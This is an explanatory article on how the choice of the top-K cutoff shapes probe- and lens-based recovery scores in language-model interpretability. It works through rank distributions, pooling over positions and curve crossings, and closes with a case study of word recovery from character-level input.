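# How the top-K cutoff affects probe-based recovery scores, and how to tell a real trend from a metric artefact

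## What a top-K recovery score measures

A top-K recovery score measures how often researchers can find a particular item, such as a word, a number or a fact, in a language model's internal state. They use it in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between its input and its output. They decode the internal state into a ranked list of candidates, check whether the right one is among the first K, and report the share of cases in which it is. The researchers choose K, commonly 1, 5 or 10, and the score depends on that choice.

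### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The full set of tokens a model has is its vocabulary. Models divide text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). For each token, the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, in a table called the input embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary.

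These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received, so the vector after layer 10 equals the original embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 10 added. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes this as a running sum. The vector at one layer, for one position in the text, is called a hidden state. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A 20-token prompt produces 560 hidden states in that model.

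After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by another table, the output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix). Some models use the same table for input and output. The multiplication gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model itself does this only with the final layer's state, and nobody designed the earlier states to be readable.

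### Probes and lenses

A readout is any method that turns a hidden state into a ranked list of candidates, such as a trained probe. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard recipe, which is to freeze the language model, collect hidden states for which the right answer is known, and train a small separate predictor to map each state to its answer. The predictor is usually linear: it multiplies the hidden state h by a learned matrix W and applies softmax. Pal and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of GPT-J's 28 layers, using 100,000 sampled tokens, and tested the probes on another 1,000. A linear probe can pick up information in whatever linear arrangement the layer holds it. However, it needs labelled data, and its success shows only that the information can be decoded, since the model may never use it.

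A lens skips the training and borrows one of the model's own tables. The best known is the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to a middle layer as though it were the last:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_out · norm(h))

Here W_out is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before W_out. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the layer 20 hidden state over the word "Tower" decodes to a list with "France" first and "Paris" third.

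The logit lens relies on the assumption that a middle layer already holds a concept in the form it will have at the output, which is often untrue. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens favours some tokens over others, is unreliable in early layers and fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, inserts a fitted matrix before the output matrix to account for how a change at the chosen layer carries through to the end of the model. If the fitted matrix is the identity, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens.

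One can also decode with the input embedding matrix, to find which input token the hidden state most resembles. This suits a study of whether a model has pieced together a word it was given, while the output matrix suits a study of what the model is about to produce. The better choice is not always obvious in advance, and *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) ran a small experiment to decide between the two. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) combined a probe with a lens by training a linear map for each layer and then comparing its output with the rows of the input embedding matrix.

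The difference matters when comparing layers. A probe is trained separately for each layer, while the logit lens applies the same output matrix at every layer. If a logit lens score rises with depth, the information may appear only in later layers, or it may be present from the start but in a form the output matrix can't decode until later.

### Rank, cutoff and score

The target is the item the study hopes to find. Its rank is its place in the readout's list, where 1 is best. *KoRe* (2026), a paper on supplying language models with facts from a database, has an explicit formula, which in words is:

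rank of target = 1 + number of candidates with a higher score than the target

The worst possible rank is the size of the vocabulary. Softmax keeps candidates in the same order, so ranking by logits and ranking by probabilities give the same result.

The cutoff K is the number of top candidates within which the target must appear to count as recovered. In the Eiffel Tower example, a study looking for "Paris" would record a failure at K = 1 and a success at K = 3. The recovery score over a whole set of targets is then:

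R(K) = (number of targets with rank K or better) ÷ (number of targets)

Suppose a study has four targets and the readout puts them at ranks 1, 3, 8 and 40.

| Cutoff K | Targets recovered | R(K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rank 1 | 25% |
| 5 | ranks 1 and 3 | 50% |
| 10 | ranks 1, 3 and 8 | 75% |
| 20 | ranks 1, 3 and 8 | 75% |

The hidden states are the same in every row. The score records only whether each target ranks in the top K. At K = 10, the target at rank 8 counts as much as the target at rank 1. The target at rank 40 counts as a miss, just as it would at rank 40,000, until K reaches 40 and the score jumps to 100%.

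Regardless of K, the score also depends on which candidates are ranked. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for numbers in hidden states, and for part of their analysis they removed every token that was not a number before ranking. If the number 112 is at rank 40 in the full vocabulary and the 39 tokens above it are all words, it moves to rank 1 on the shortened list. *Revisit What You See* (2025), which decodes the hidden states a model computes for image patches, reports scores over both the full vocabulary and a list of object names. A cutoff of 5 is much stricter on a list of 50,000 candidates than on a list of 20, so K is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the list.

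A recovery score also depends on which token it targets. Rizwan and colleagues look for the token that the model received at that position. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) looks for the token that the model will eventually predict, and counts a layer as correct if that token is among the layer's top three. This second kind of score must reach 100% at the last layer, where the readout is the model's prediction, so part of its upward slope follows from how the score is defined.

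### Pooling over positions

So far each target has belonged to one hidden state. Some studies do not know in advance where in the text to look, and they count a target as found if it is in the top K at any of several positions. This is a pooled recovery score. Let T be the set of distinct targets in a text with M positions, and let L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_M be the top-K lists at those positions. Then:

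R_pooled(K) = |T ∩ (L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ L_M)| ÷ |T|

The vertical bars mean "the number of items in". The score is the number of targets that appear in at least one of the lists, divided by the total number of targets. Equivalently, a target counts as recovered if its best rank at any position is K or better. A word ranked 30 at one position, 12 at the next and 4 at the one after is therefore recovered at K = 5. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score, with K = 5, to test whether models rebuild whole words from text that arrives one character at a time.

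Pooling makes a target more likely to turn up by chance. A question of 60 characters has 60 lists, so at K = 5 the merged list can hold up to 300 different tokens. *KoRe* is much stricter for answers that are several tokens long. It takes the worst rank among the tokens, so a name whose tokens rank 1, 2 and 9 is a miss at K = 5. Both papers would describe their cutoff as the top five, even though the tests are very different.

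### The share of the top K that is relevant

R(K) measures how many of the targets appear in the top-K list. A similar-looking measure, the share of the list that is relevant, behaves quite differently.

The best-known example in interpretability is the attributes rate, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts. They wanted to know whether the hidden state at the end of a name, say "Iron Man", contains things associated with that name. For each subject they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs and kept the ones that actually mentioned the subject, about 58 on average for GPT-2. They split these into tokens and dropped duplicates, very common words and anything shorter than three characters. What remained was a set of plausible attributes, on average 1,154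 tokens per subject for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J. They then decoded the hidden state, took the top 50 tokens and computed:

attributes rate = (number of the top K tokens that are in the attribute set) ÷ K, with K = 50

In the upper layers of both models, the rate came close to 50%, or about 25 of 50 tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the high-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They also included "3" and "2", which may well refer to the film sequels but are too short to be in the attribute set.

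K is in the denominator of this formula, and the numerator can never exceed the size of the attribute set, so a large K limits how high the rate can be. For a typical GPT-2 subject with 1,154 attributes, the rate at K = 5,000 cannot be higher than about 23%, even if the readout ranks every attribute at the top. At K = 50,000, roughly the whole vocabulary, the rate is about 2.3% at every layer because the list contains almost every token. The rate can rise at some steps, such as from 0% to 50% when the first token is irrelevant and the second is relevant. But it has to fall at some point as K increases, whereas R(K) can only rise or stay level.

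The two measures can give very different scores for the same list. If 25 of the top 50 tokens are relevant, the attributes rate is 50%. A recovery score with all 1,154 attributes as targets would be about 2%, because the list contains only 25 of them. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which one is being reported. Whether the attributes rate is a good measure of knowledge is a separate question. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) used it to compare models trained on different academic fields and got no reliable signal.

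### One score with several names, and one letter with several meanings

Interpretability papers do not keep to the textbook distinction between precision at K and Hits@K, and the same kind of count appears under many labels. *Attribute Acquisition in Ontology based on Representation Learning of Hierarchical Classes* (2019) sets out the distinction clearly. If 7 of the top 10 results are relevant, precision at 10 is 0.7. If 88 of 100 cases have at least one relevant result in the top 10, Hits@10 is 0.88.

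| Name in the paper | Source | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@k | *KoRe* | Every token of the right answer is in the top k |
| Precision@k | Pal and colleagues | The readout's first choice is in the model's own top k |
| At-least-one recall@k | *Revisit What You See* | At least one correct object name is in the top k |
| Logit lens accuracy | *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* | The model's final prediction is in the layer's top 3 |
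| Top-1 accuracy | Rizwan and colleagues | The input token is in first place |
| Word recovery score | Yang and colleagues | The token is in the top K at any position |

"Precision@k" is the label most likely to mislead. When each case has one right answer, textbook precision cannot exceed 1/k, which is 10% at k = 10, so a paper that reports a higher figure for such cases is counting hits. Pal and colleagues also swap the roles, taking the list of k tokens from the model's real output and a single guess from the readout. Their count still rises with k. "Recall@k" is less troublesome because, with one target per case, recall is either 0 or 1, and its average is exactly R(K).

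K also has other meanings. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents a hidden state using a few active units from a large set. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a "TopK" version, also adopted by *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which keeps the k largest units and sets the others to zero. Brauer and colleagues use k for the number of meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, that they insert between a question and its answer. Geva and colleagues use it for the 50 tokens in the attributes rate and, elsewhere in the same paper, for the number of neighbouring layers in which they block attention. Varying k in these other senses changes the experiment itself, whereas varying the cutoff only changes how a finished experiment is scored and so takes almost no extra work.

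### What rides on the choice of K

Researchers usually use a recovery score to support a comparison, which may not hold at a different cutoff.

Papers often use the score to compare layers. They plot it against depth at a fixed K and use the curve's shape to claim that information appears at one layer, peaks at another and fades afterwards. That shape may not hold at other values of K. With a cutoff of 3, Kimi-Audio, one of the two models in the audio study, scores zero until layer 19 and then climbs steeply. The curve would look the same whether the prediction was at rank 4 or rank 4,000 in the earlier layers.

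The other common comparison is between models or methods, whose ranking may or may not change with k. The best method in Pal and colleagues' study beat the strongest alternative by nearly the same margin at k = 1, 5 and 10 (24.8%, 25.3% and 25.1%). In *KoRe*, the ranking reverses on a set of simple factual questions. These scores come from the model's final output, but the arithmetic is the same as for a hidden state. At k = 1, the paper's own system scores 51.5%, and a baseline that pastes the relevant facts into the prompt as text scores 6.2%. At k = 10, the baseline is ahead, 82.5% to 77.8%. The paper suggests, but did not test, that this happens because the baseline model tends to open with conversational preamble, so the right answer is high on its list but not first.

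## Why the score rises with K, and when curves shift or cross

A recovery score at one cutoff is one point on the curve R(K), where K runs from 1 to the number of candidates. R(K) is the share of targets ranked K or better, so the curve is the cumulative distribution of the ranks. Changing K moves the score along this curve. Two layers with differently shaped curves can have very different scores at one cutoff and the same score at another.

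### The curve behind the score

*MobileRec* (2023), which presents a dataset for recommending phone apps, writes the score in a form that makes the link to ranks explicit. Let w(r) be the share of targets at exactly rank r. Then:

R(K) = w(1) + w(2) + … + w(K)

Raising the cutoff from K − 1 to K adds w(K) to the score. Because w(K) is a share, it can't be negative, so the score never falls as K rises. In the earlier example with targets at ranks 1, 3, 8 and 40, the score rises by 25 points at each of those ranks and stays the same everywhere else.

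When K equals the number of candidates, every target is on the list, so the score is 100% for any layer of any model, including a model with random weights. Researchers who match photographs of the same person taken by different cameras have long plotted the same curve, called the cumulative matching characteristic. *Survey on Reliable Deep Learning-Based Person Re-Identification Models* (2020) notes that this curve increases by definition and ends at 1.

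Since all the steps add up to 100%, at most 20 values of K can each add five points or more, but many smaller steps can still produce a large rise. Balestra, Mayr and Müller (2024), in *Ranking Evaluation Metrics from a Group-Theoretic Perspective*, call a metric stable if moving the cutoff by one place barely changes it. They recommend checking the result at k and again at k + i, with i chosen freely. The size of i matters because a score that gains 1.5 points per place changes little from K = 5 to K = 6 but rises by 22.5 points from K = 5 to K = 20.

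The shared endpoint also limits the gap between two layers. If the weaker layer scores 90%, the stronger one can't be more than 10 points ahead. The gap is also limited when scores are low: if the stronger layer scores only 4%, the gap can't exceed 4 points. A 40-point gap at K = 5 must eventually shrink to zero as K grows, even if the difference between the layers is real. We can therefore conclude very little from a smaller gap at K = 100 alone, unless both scores are still well below 100%.

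Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*. They consider a score at a single cutoff less suitable for comparing models because it treats near and distant misses alike. Their paper is about software that fills in missing facts in databases, where this score is standard. The full set of ranks distinguishes near misses from distant ones. R(K) at every K is enough to work out how many targets are at each rank, but not which ones.

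### When one layer is ahead at every K

Suppose a paper reports that layer 20 recovers more than layer 10. The claim holds at every cutoff if layer 20's curve is never below layer 10's:

R₂₀(K) ≥ R₁₀(K) for every K

Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance and use it to compare investments. Their papers usually reverse the inequality because a larger profit is better, whereas here a smaller rank is better.

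*Distorted stochastic dominance* (Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti, 2019) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to check by hand. For two layers with the same number of targets, this means sorting each layer's ranks from best to worst and comparing the lists place by place. Here are three invented layers with four targets each.

| Layer | Best rank | Second | Third | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
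| X | 1 | 3 | 8 | 40 |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 9 | 60 |
| Z | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

X has a lower number than Y in every column, so X never scores below Y at any cutoff. X has a lower number than Z in the first two columns but a higher one in the last two, so which of them scores higher depends on the cutoff. At K = 3, X scores 50% and Z scores 25%. At K = 6, X still scores 50%, but Z scores 100%.

The columns need not refer to the same targets, so the word at rank 1 in layer X may be at rank 60 in layer Y. If every target ranks better in one layer than in the other, that layer dominates, but a layer can also dominate when many individual targets rank worse in it.

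*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states the standard result that one quantity dominates another exactly when its average is at least as high under every bounded function that never decreases. So if one layer's ranks dominate another's, that layer scores at least as high under any rule that never gives a worse rank more credit. This covers top-K scores at every K, as well as measures that average over all cutoffs.

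Dominance is a demanding condition, as Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti point out, and many pairs satisfy it in neither direction. A better average rank isn't enough to establish it. A study also tests only a sample of targets. With 200 targets, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so two curves that lie close together may cross by chance. *PySDTest* (2023) describes software for testing whether dominance holds given this sampling error.

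### A simple model of ranks

A formula for the curve helps show how far a result can move with K. Ranks in a vocabulary of 50,000 are very unevenly spread, and moving from rank 1 to rank 10 matters much more than moving from 10,001 to 10,010, so it makes sense to use the base-10 logarithm of the rank. Rank 1 becomes 0, rank 10 becomes 1 and rank 10,000 becomes 4.

Suppose that log₁₀ rank follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and spread s, where s is the standard deviation. Then:

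R(K) = Φ((log₁₀ K − m) ÷ s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is about 16% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The median rank is 10 to the power m, so if m = 1, half of the targets are in the top 10.

A low m means that the typical target ranks well. A low s means that the targets all have similar ranks, and a high s means that some are near the top while others are thousands of places down.

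Real ranks are unlikely to follow this teaching model closely. It treats rank as continuous and allows ranks below 1, which should be read as rank 1. It also places some targets beyond the end of the vocabulary, about 8% of them with m = 4, s = 0.5 and GPT-J's 50,400-token vocabulary. In the middle of the range, where studies usually set K, the model is good enough to show what changes and what stays the same.

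### How the onset layer moves

Many studies report an onset layer, the first layer at which the score reaches some level, such as 50%. Its position depends on how the typical rank changes with depth. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which added a small trained correction to the logit lens at each layer, found that the decoded predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final output. Each successive layer had lower perplexity, meaning it gave the correct next token a higher probability. The paper measured probabilities, not ranks, but its results make it reasonable to start by assuming that rank also improves steadily with depth.

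Suppose, then, that m falls in a straight line:

m = 4 − 0.25 × layer

The median rank starts at 10,000 and falls by a factor of ten every four layers, so its base-10 logarithm, m, starts at 4 and falls by 0.25 per layer. The score reaches 50% when m equals log₁₀ K, so the onset layer is (4 − log₁₀ K) ÷ 0.25. If m instead falls by 1 per layer, the divisor is 1.

| Cutoff K | Onset if m falls by 0.25 per layer | Onset if m falls by 1 per layer |
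|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 2.7 |

In the slow case, the choice between K = 1 and K = 20 moves the onset by more than five layers. In the fast case it moves by 1.3. The general rule is:

shift in onset = (change in log₁₀ K) ÷ (fall in m per layer)

Multiplying K by ten therefore moves the onset four layers earlier in the slow case and one layer earlier in the fast case. Defining the onset at 10% or 90% changes its layer but not the size of these shifts. Treating rank as continuous affects K = 1 the most. If everything up to 1.5 counts as rank 1, and the other cutoffs are also extended by 0.5, the K = 1 onset in the slow case moves from layer 16 to 15.3 and the other two move by less than 0.2 layers.

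Real models have only whole layers, which can hide a shift completely. In the fast case, the score first reaches 50% at layer 4 for both K = 1 and K = 5, because the ranks improve so quickly that both crossings fall between the same two layers. A paper that tested only those cutoffs would report that the onset doesn't depend on K, which would be accurate for this model.

If m falls linearly across layers and s is the same at every layer, changing K shifts the whole layerwise curve sideways without changing its shape. But a paper can only plot the layers the model has, and the part of the curve within those layers may look quite different after the shift. The next table uses the slow case with s = 0.5.

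| Layer | R(1) | R(5) | R(20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| 12 | 2.3% | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 97.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The typical rank improves by a factor of ten every four layers throughout, but the shape of the score curve depends on K. In a model with only 12 layers, the score would barely rise above zero at K = 1 but would climb steeply to 73% at K = 20. In a deeper model, the score rises by 48 points between layers 16 and 20 at K = 1, but by only half a point at K = 20. An author using K = 20 could therefore conclude that the information is complete by layer 16, while one using K = 1 could conclude that half of it arrives afterwards.

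To get a peak, suppose m falls as before until layer 14, where it reaches 0.5, and then rises at the same rate. With s = 0.5, the score peaks at layer 14 for every K, but the peak's height is 16% at K = 1, 65% at K = 5 and 95% at K = 20. At K = 1 the score never reaches 50%, so there is no onset to report. At K = 5 it is above 50% between layers 13.2 and 14.8, which in a real model includes only layer 14. At K = 20 it stays above 50% from layer 11 to layer 17. Readers would probably take the K = 1 curve as weak evidence, the K = 5 curve as a brief spike and the K = 20 curve as a long plateau.

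The correct answer's rank often improves unevenly across layers. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) tracked this rank through the layers of a compressed version of the language model Mamba-2. When the answer was a capital city, its rank levelled off between 3 and 5 and never reached 1, so these prompts have an onset at K = 5 but none at K = 1. The answer reached first place for only one prompt, "Two plus two equals four", at layer 31.

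*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives an example closer to the straight line. In a 12-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B, the token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the final layer. The onset for this one token is then layer 6 at K = 20 and layer 12 at K = 1. Its log₁₀ rank falls by about 0.22 per layer on average, close to the slow case above. If the fall were steady, C would enter the top five at about layer 9.

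Shortening the list of candidates can shift a curve in much the same way as raising K. Recommender systems researchers often rank the right item against a random sample of alternatives to save time. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) shows that a top-k score on the sample matches the score on the full list at a different cutoff, and that the two cutoffs are related roughly linearly. With a 1% sample, a target that has 500 candidates above it in the full list has about five above it in the sample, so K = 5 on the sample is roughly K = 500 on the full list. In the slow case, this would move the onset about eight layers earlier than K = 5 on the full list. Keeping only the numbers, or only a set of object names, is not random sampling and may help some targets much more than others.

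### How two curves cross

So far s has been the same at every layer, and no two curves have crossed. In the log-rank model, curves with equal s never cross, because normal distributions with equal spreads differ only in position, so the one with the lower m is ahead at every K. *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (Xie, Sun and Zou, 2026) gives the matching condition for investment returns whose logarithms are normal. One investment dominates another only if the spreads are equal and its mean is higher. If the spreads differ at all, the curves cross somewhere.

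For example, if model A has m = 1.0 and s = 0.3, and model B has m = 1.2 and s = 1.0, the median rank is 10 in A and about 16 in B. Most of A's targets are between ranks 5 and 20, while B has some at rank 1 and others far down the list.

| Cutoff K | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12% |
| 5 | 16% | 31% |
| 10 | 50% | 42% |
| 20 | 84% | 54% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% |

At K = 5, B recovers almost twice as many targets as A. At K = 20, A is 30 points ahead. The crossing is where the two formulas give the same score, which happens when both have the same number inside Φ:

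(log₁₀ K* − m_A) ÷ s_A = (log₁₀ K* − m_B) ÷ s_B

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in log₁₀ K* gives:

log₁₀ K* = (m_A·s_B − m_B·s_A) ÷ (s_B − s_A)

For these models, that is (1.0 × 1.0 − 1.2 × 0.3) ÷ 0.7, or 0.914, so K* is about 8. B is still very slightly ahead at K = 8, and A is ahead at K = 9. Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti derive the height of the crossing as Φ((m_A − m_B) ÷ (s_B − s_A)), which gives 39% for both models.

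Both results are correct. B is better at putting targets at the very top, while A is better at keeping them all among the leading candidates. B's strength may matter most to a researcher who wants to know whether a model has clearly selected a word, while A's will matter to one who plans to pass the top 20 candidates to a second program for checking. It would be a mistake to report either cutoff alone and conclude that one model "contains more information".

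The same arithmetic can reverse a trend across layers. Suppose B's numbers describe layer 10 of a model and A's describe layer 20. At K = 5, the score falls from 31% to 16% between the two layers, so a reader might conclude that the information fades. At K = 20, it rises from 54% to 84%, and the same reader might conclude that the information builds up. This could happen if the earlier layer encodes a few easy targets precisely and the rest not at all, while the later layer encodes all of them roughly.

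If the two medians are equal, the curves cross at the median, where both models score 50%. *Gaussian-Dirichlet Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning* (2017) uses this case, two bell curves with the same centre and different widths, as its example of a pair that first-order dominance can't rank.

Some curves cross outside the range of possible cutoffs. If one model has m = 1.0 and s = 0.3, and the other has m = 2.0 and s = 0.4, the formula puts K* at 0.01. The smallest possible cutoff is 1, so the first model is ahead at every cutoff. In practice, a reversal is likely only when the spreads differ a lot or the means are close.

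Real rank distributions can cross more than once, unlike two bell curves with different spreads, which cross only once. *Group Membership Prediction* (2015) reports matching rates for several methods on VIPeR, a collection of pedestrian photographs. Here are the rates for the paper's own method and three others, at the cutoffs reported for all four.

| Method | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
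| The paper's own | 33.5% | 59.5% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| LADF | 29.3% | 61.0% | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| VW-CooC | 30.7% | 63.0% | 76.0% | 81.0% |
| Mid-level filters | 29.1% | 52.3% | 65.9% | 73.9% |

The paper's method beats LADF at K = 1 and loses to it at K = 5, 10 and 15. Against VW-CooC it wins at K = 1, loses at 5 and 10, and leads again by 0.3 points at 15, so the curves cross twice. That lead is small enough to be noise. The mid-level filters trail the paper's method by 4 to 8 points at all four cutoffs.

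### Pooling acts like a larger K

Only a target's best rank across positions matters to a pooled score, so the pooled curve is the cumulative distribution of the best rank. Suppose for now that the positions are independent and that each has the same chance R(K) of a hit. The target is missed only if all M positions miss it, and the chance of that is (1 − R(K)) multiplied by itself M times. So:

R_pooled(K) = 1 − (1 − R(K))^M

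Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti give the same expression for the smallest of several independent draws. With a 1% hit rate at each position, 100 positions give a pooled score of 63%. If a larger K raises the hit rate to 2%, the pooled score is 87%. Doubling the text to 200 positions at a 1% hit rate also gives 87%. When the hit rate is low, the pooled score depends almost entirely on the number of positions, M, multiplied by the hit rate, R(K), so a longer input and a larger K have nearly the same effect.

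In the log-rank model's slow case (s = 0.5), the score at a single position with K = 1 reaches 50% at layer 16. Pooling over 100 independent positions moves that point to about layer 11, the same shift as raising K to about 17 at one position. A test that pools over a long text with K = 1 may therefore be looser than one that uses a single position with K = 10.

Pooling also makes the climb look more like a sharp transition. With one position, the score rises from 10% to 90% between layers 13.4 and 18.6. With 100 positions, it does so between layers 9.9 and 12, even though the hidden states improve at the same gradual rate in both cases.

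When two layers have the same number of positions, pooling can't change which one is ahead. The formula turns a higher single-position score into a higher pooled score, and Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti note that a shared transformation of this kind always preserves first-order dominance. But pooling can make a difference very hard to see. When models A and B are pooled over ten positions, their curves still cross at K = 8, but both score about 99% there, and A's 30-point lead at K = 20 shrinks to less than a tenth of a point.

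Comparisons between texts of different lengths are less safe. If each position independently has a 1% chance of a hit, the chance of at least one hit is 18% over 20 positions and 95% over 300. A dataset with longer questions will therefore tend to have a higher pooled score even if the model processes both datasets equally well. Brauer and colleagues have a similar problem because they vary the number of filler tokens and combine the readouts over all of them. The formula doesn't apply directly, since they aggregate scores instead of taking the best rank, but the number of positions still changes along with the condition they are studying.

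Positions in a real text are not independent. Neighbouring hidden states are often similar, so checking a second position often adds little. The pooled score would be 1%, the same as for one position, if all 100 positions always gave the same list, and 100% if no two positions ever found the same target. The 63% figure is between these extremes, and you need a study's actual lists to tell where it falls.

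The hit rate also varies by position. Suppose a word has a 50% chance of appearing in the top K at its own last character and a 1% chance at each of 99 unrelated positions. If the positions are independent, the pooled score is 82%, and the extra 32 points come from the unrelated positions. One can check for this by counting only the positions where the target should be. When Yang and colleagues counted each word only at its own characters, their recovery scores fell slightly.

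## A study whose layerwise curves kept their shape: word recovery

Yang and colleagues repeated their analysis at six cutoffs to check whether their conclusions depend on K. They study what happens inside a language model when text arrives one character at a time. Many models cope with such text even though their training does not normally include it. *Broken Tokens?* tested models on 20 benchmarks and found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 90.8% of their usual performance. Yang and colleagues think this is because the models reassemble the characters into words in their hidden states, a process the researchers call word recovery.

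### How the study scores a layer

A model's usual tokenizer turns the question "What is natural gas?" into a handful of tokens, most of them whole words. Yang and colleagues feed in the 20 or so characters separately, so every layer has one hidden state per character. They decode each of these with the input embedding matrix:

p = softmax(W_embed · h)

They then compute the pooled recovery score for each layer. The targets are the tokens that the usual tokenizer would have produced. If the question has five of these tokens and four appear somewhere in the top-K lists, the layer scores 80%. The definition drops repeated tokens but keeps one-character tokens such as the question mark, which the model receives whole and doesn't need to rebuild.

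The main experiments use K = 5, three models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA cover school science, and CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge. The table gives each model's peak recovery score (its highest at any layer) and the change in its accuracy, in percentage points, when the questions are given as characters.

| Question set | Gemma-2-9B-It: peak | Accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: peak | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: peak | Accuracy |
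|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.8% | −3.5 | 53.8% | −2.3 | 69.9% | −35.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | −4.0 | 55.4% | −4.0 | 71.2% | −33.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 96.4% | −5.9 | 51.1% | −9.1 | 55.9% | −33.4 |
| OpenbookQA | 95.7% | −7.8 | 51.6% | −8.2 | 58.6% | −30.8 |

Peak recovery ranges from 51.1% to 96.8%. In Gemma, most words are recoverable from the early layers onward. In Llama, about a quarter are recoverable early, and the share rises sharply in the middle-to-late layers. Each model's curve looks much the same on all four question sets.

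### The sweep from K = 1 to K = 20

Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with K set to 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. The scores necessarily rose with K. They report that the onset layer and the way the curves level off were "largely unchanged", and conclude that their findings do not depend on a particular K.

The study plots Gemma's curves at all six cutoffs on all four question sets. But Gemma is also the model whose curves should move least as K changes. If its typical rank improves by a factor of ten per layer, the onset-shift formula gives a shift of only 1.3 layers between K = 1 and K = 20, which is hard to see on a plot of 42 layers. The peak also has little room to rise. On ARC-Easy it is already 96.8% at K = 5, so raising K to 20 can add at most 3.2 points.

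Llama is a harder test because its curve has a long middle section where most words are still missing. Suppose 25% of words are in the top five at the end of the first stage and another 40% rank between 6 and 20. At K = 20, the first stage would reach 65%, and the second would look small. If the missing words rank in the thousands instead, each stage will look the same at both cutoffs.

The current version of the paper has a sweep figure only for Gemma, so it does not show whether Llama's two stages persist when K changes or whether the three models keep their order. An earlier version had a figure for each model and drew the same conclusion. Neither version defines the onset numerically or quantifies how far it moved, so "largely unchanged" is a judgement by eye. Such judgements can vary. The earlier version described both Llama's and Qwen's curves as two-stage, while the current one describes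 only Llama's that way.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) give better evidence, in *From Tokens to Words*, that word recovery does not depend on a large K. They split words that Llama2-7B normally handles as single tokens into two to five pieces each. They decoded only the hidden state at the last piece, again with the input embedding matrix, and counted a success only if the original word ranked first. This amounts to K = 1 with no pooling over positions. The score still peaked above 80%, at layer 15, before declining. For misspelled words it reached about 40%. These inputs are easier than single characters and the model is different, so the result supports the existence of word recovery more than the particular curves in Yang and colleagues' paper.

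### Counting a word only at its own letters

Yang and colleagues' stricter check, which counts a word only if it is in the top five at one of its own characters, lowered the scores slightly. The models and question sets ranked in the same order, and the curves still showed Gemma's early rise and Llama's two stages.

This is good evidence that stray matches elsewhere in the text do not produce the main result. For the word "gas" in the example above, the stricter version cuts the number of lists from about 20 to three or four, and the merged list from at most 100 tokens to at most 20. K stays at 5 throughout, so the check tests the effect of pooling, and the conclusions could still fail at K = 1 or K = 20. The check also tightens the test unevenly, since a 12-letter word still has 12 chances to appear while a two-letter word has two.

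### Comparing the three models

Across these three models, those that recover more words don't lose less accuracy, although one might expect them to if rebuilding words is what lets a model cope with separate characters. On ARC-Easy, Qwen has the lowest peak recovery (53.8%) and the smallest loss (2.3 points), while Llama recovers 69.9% and loses 35.8 points. Llama recovers more than Qwen on every question set and loses at least 22 points more on each. Within Llama, the two sets with the highest recovery also have the largest losses.

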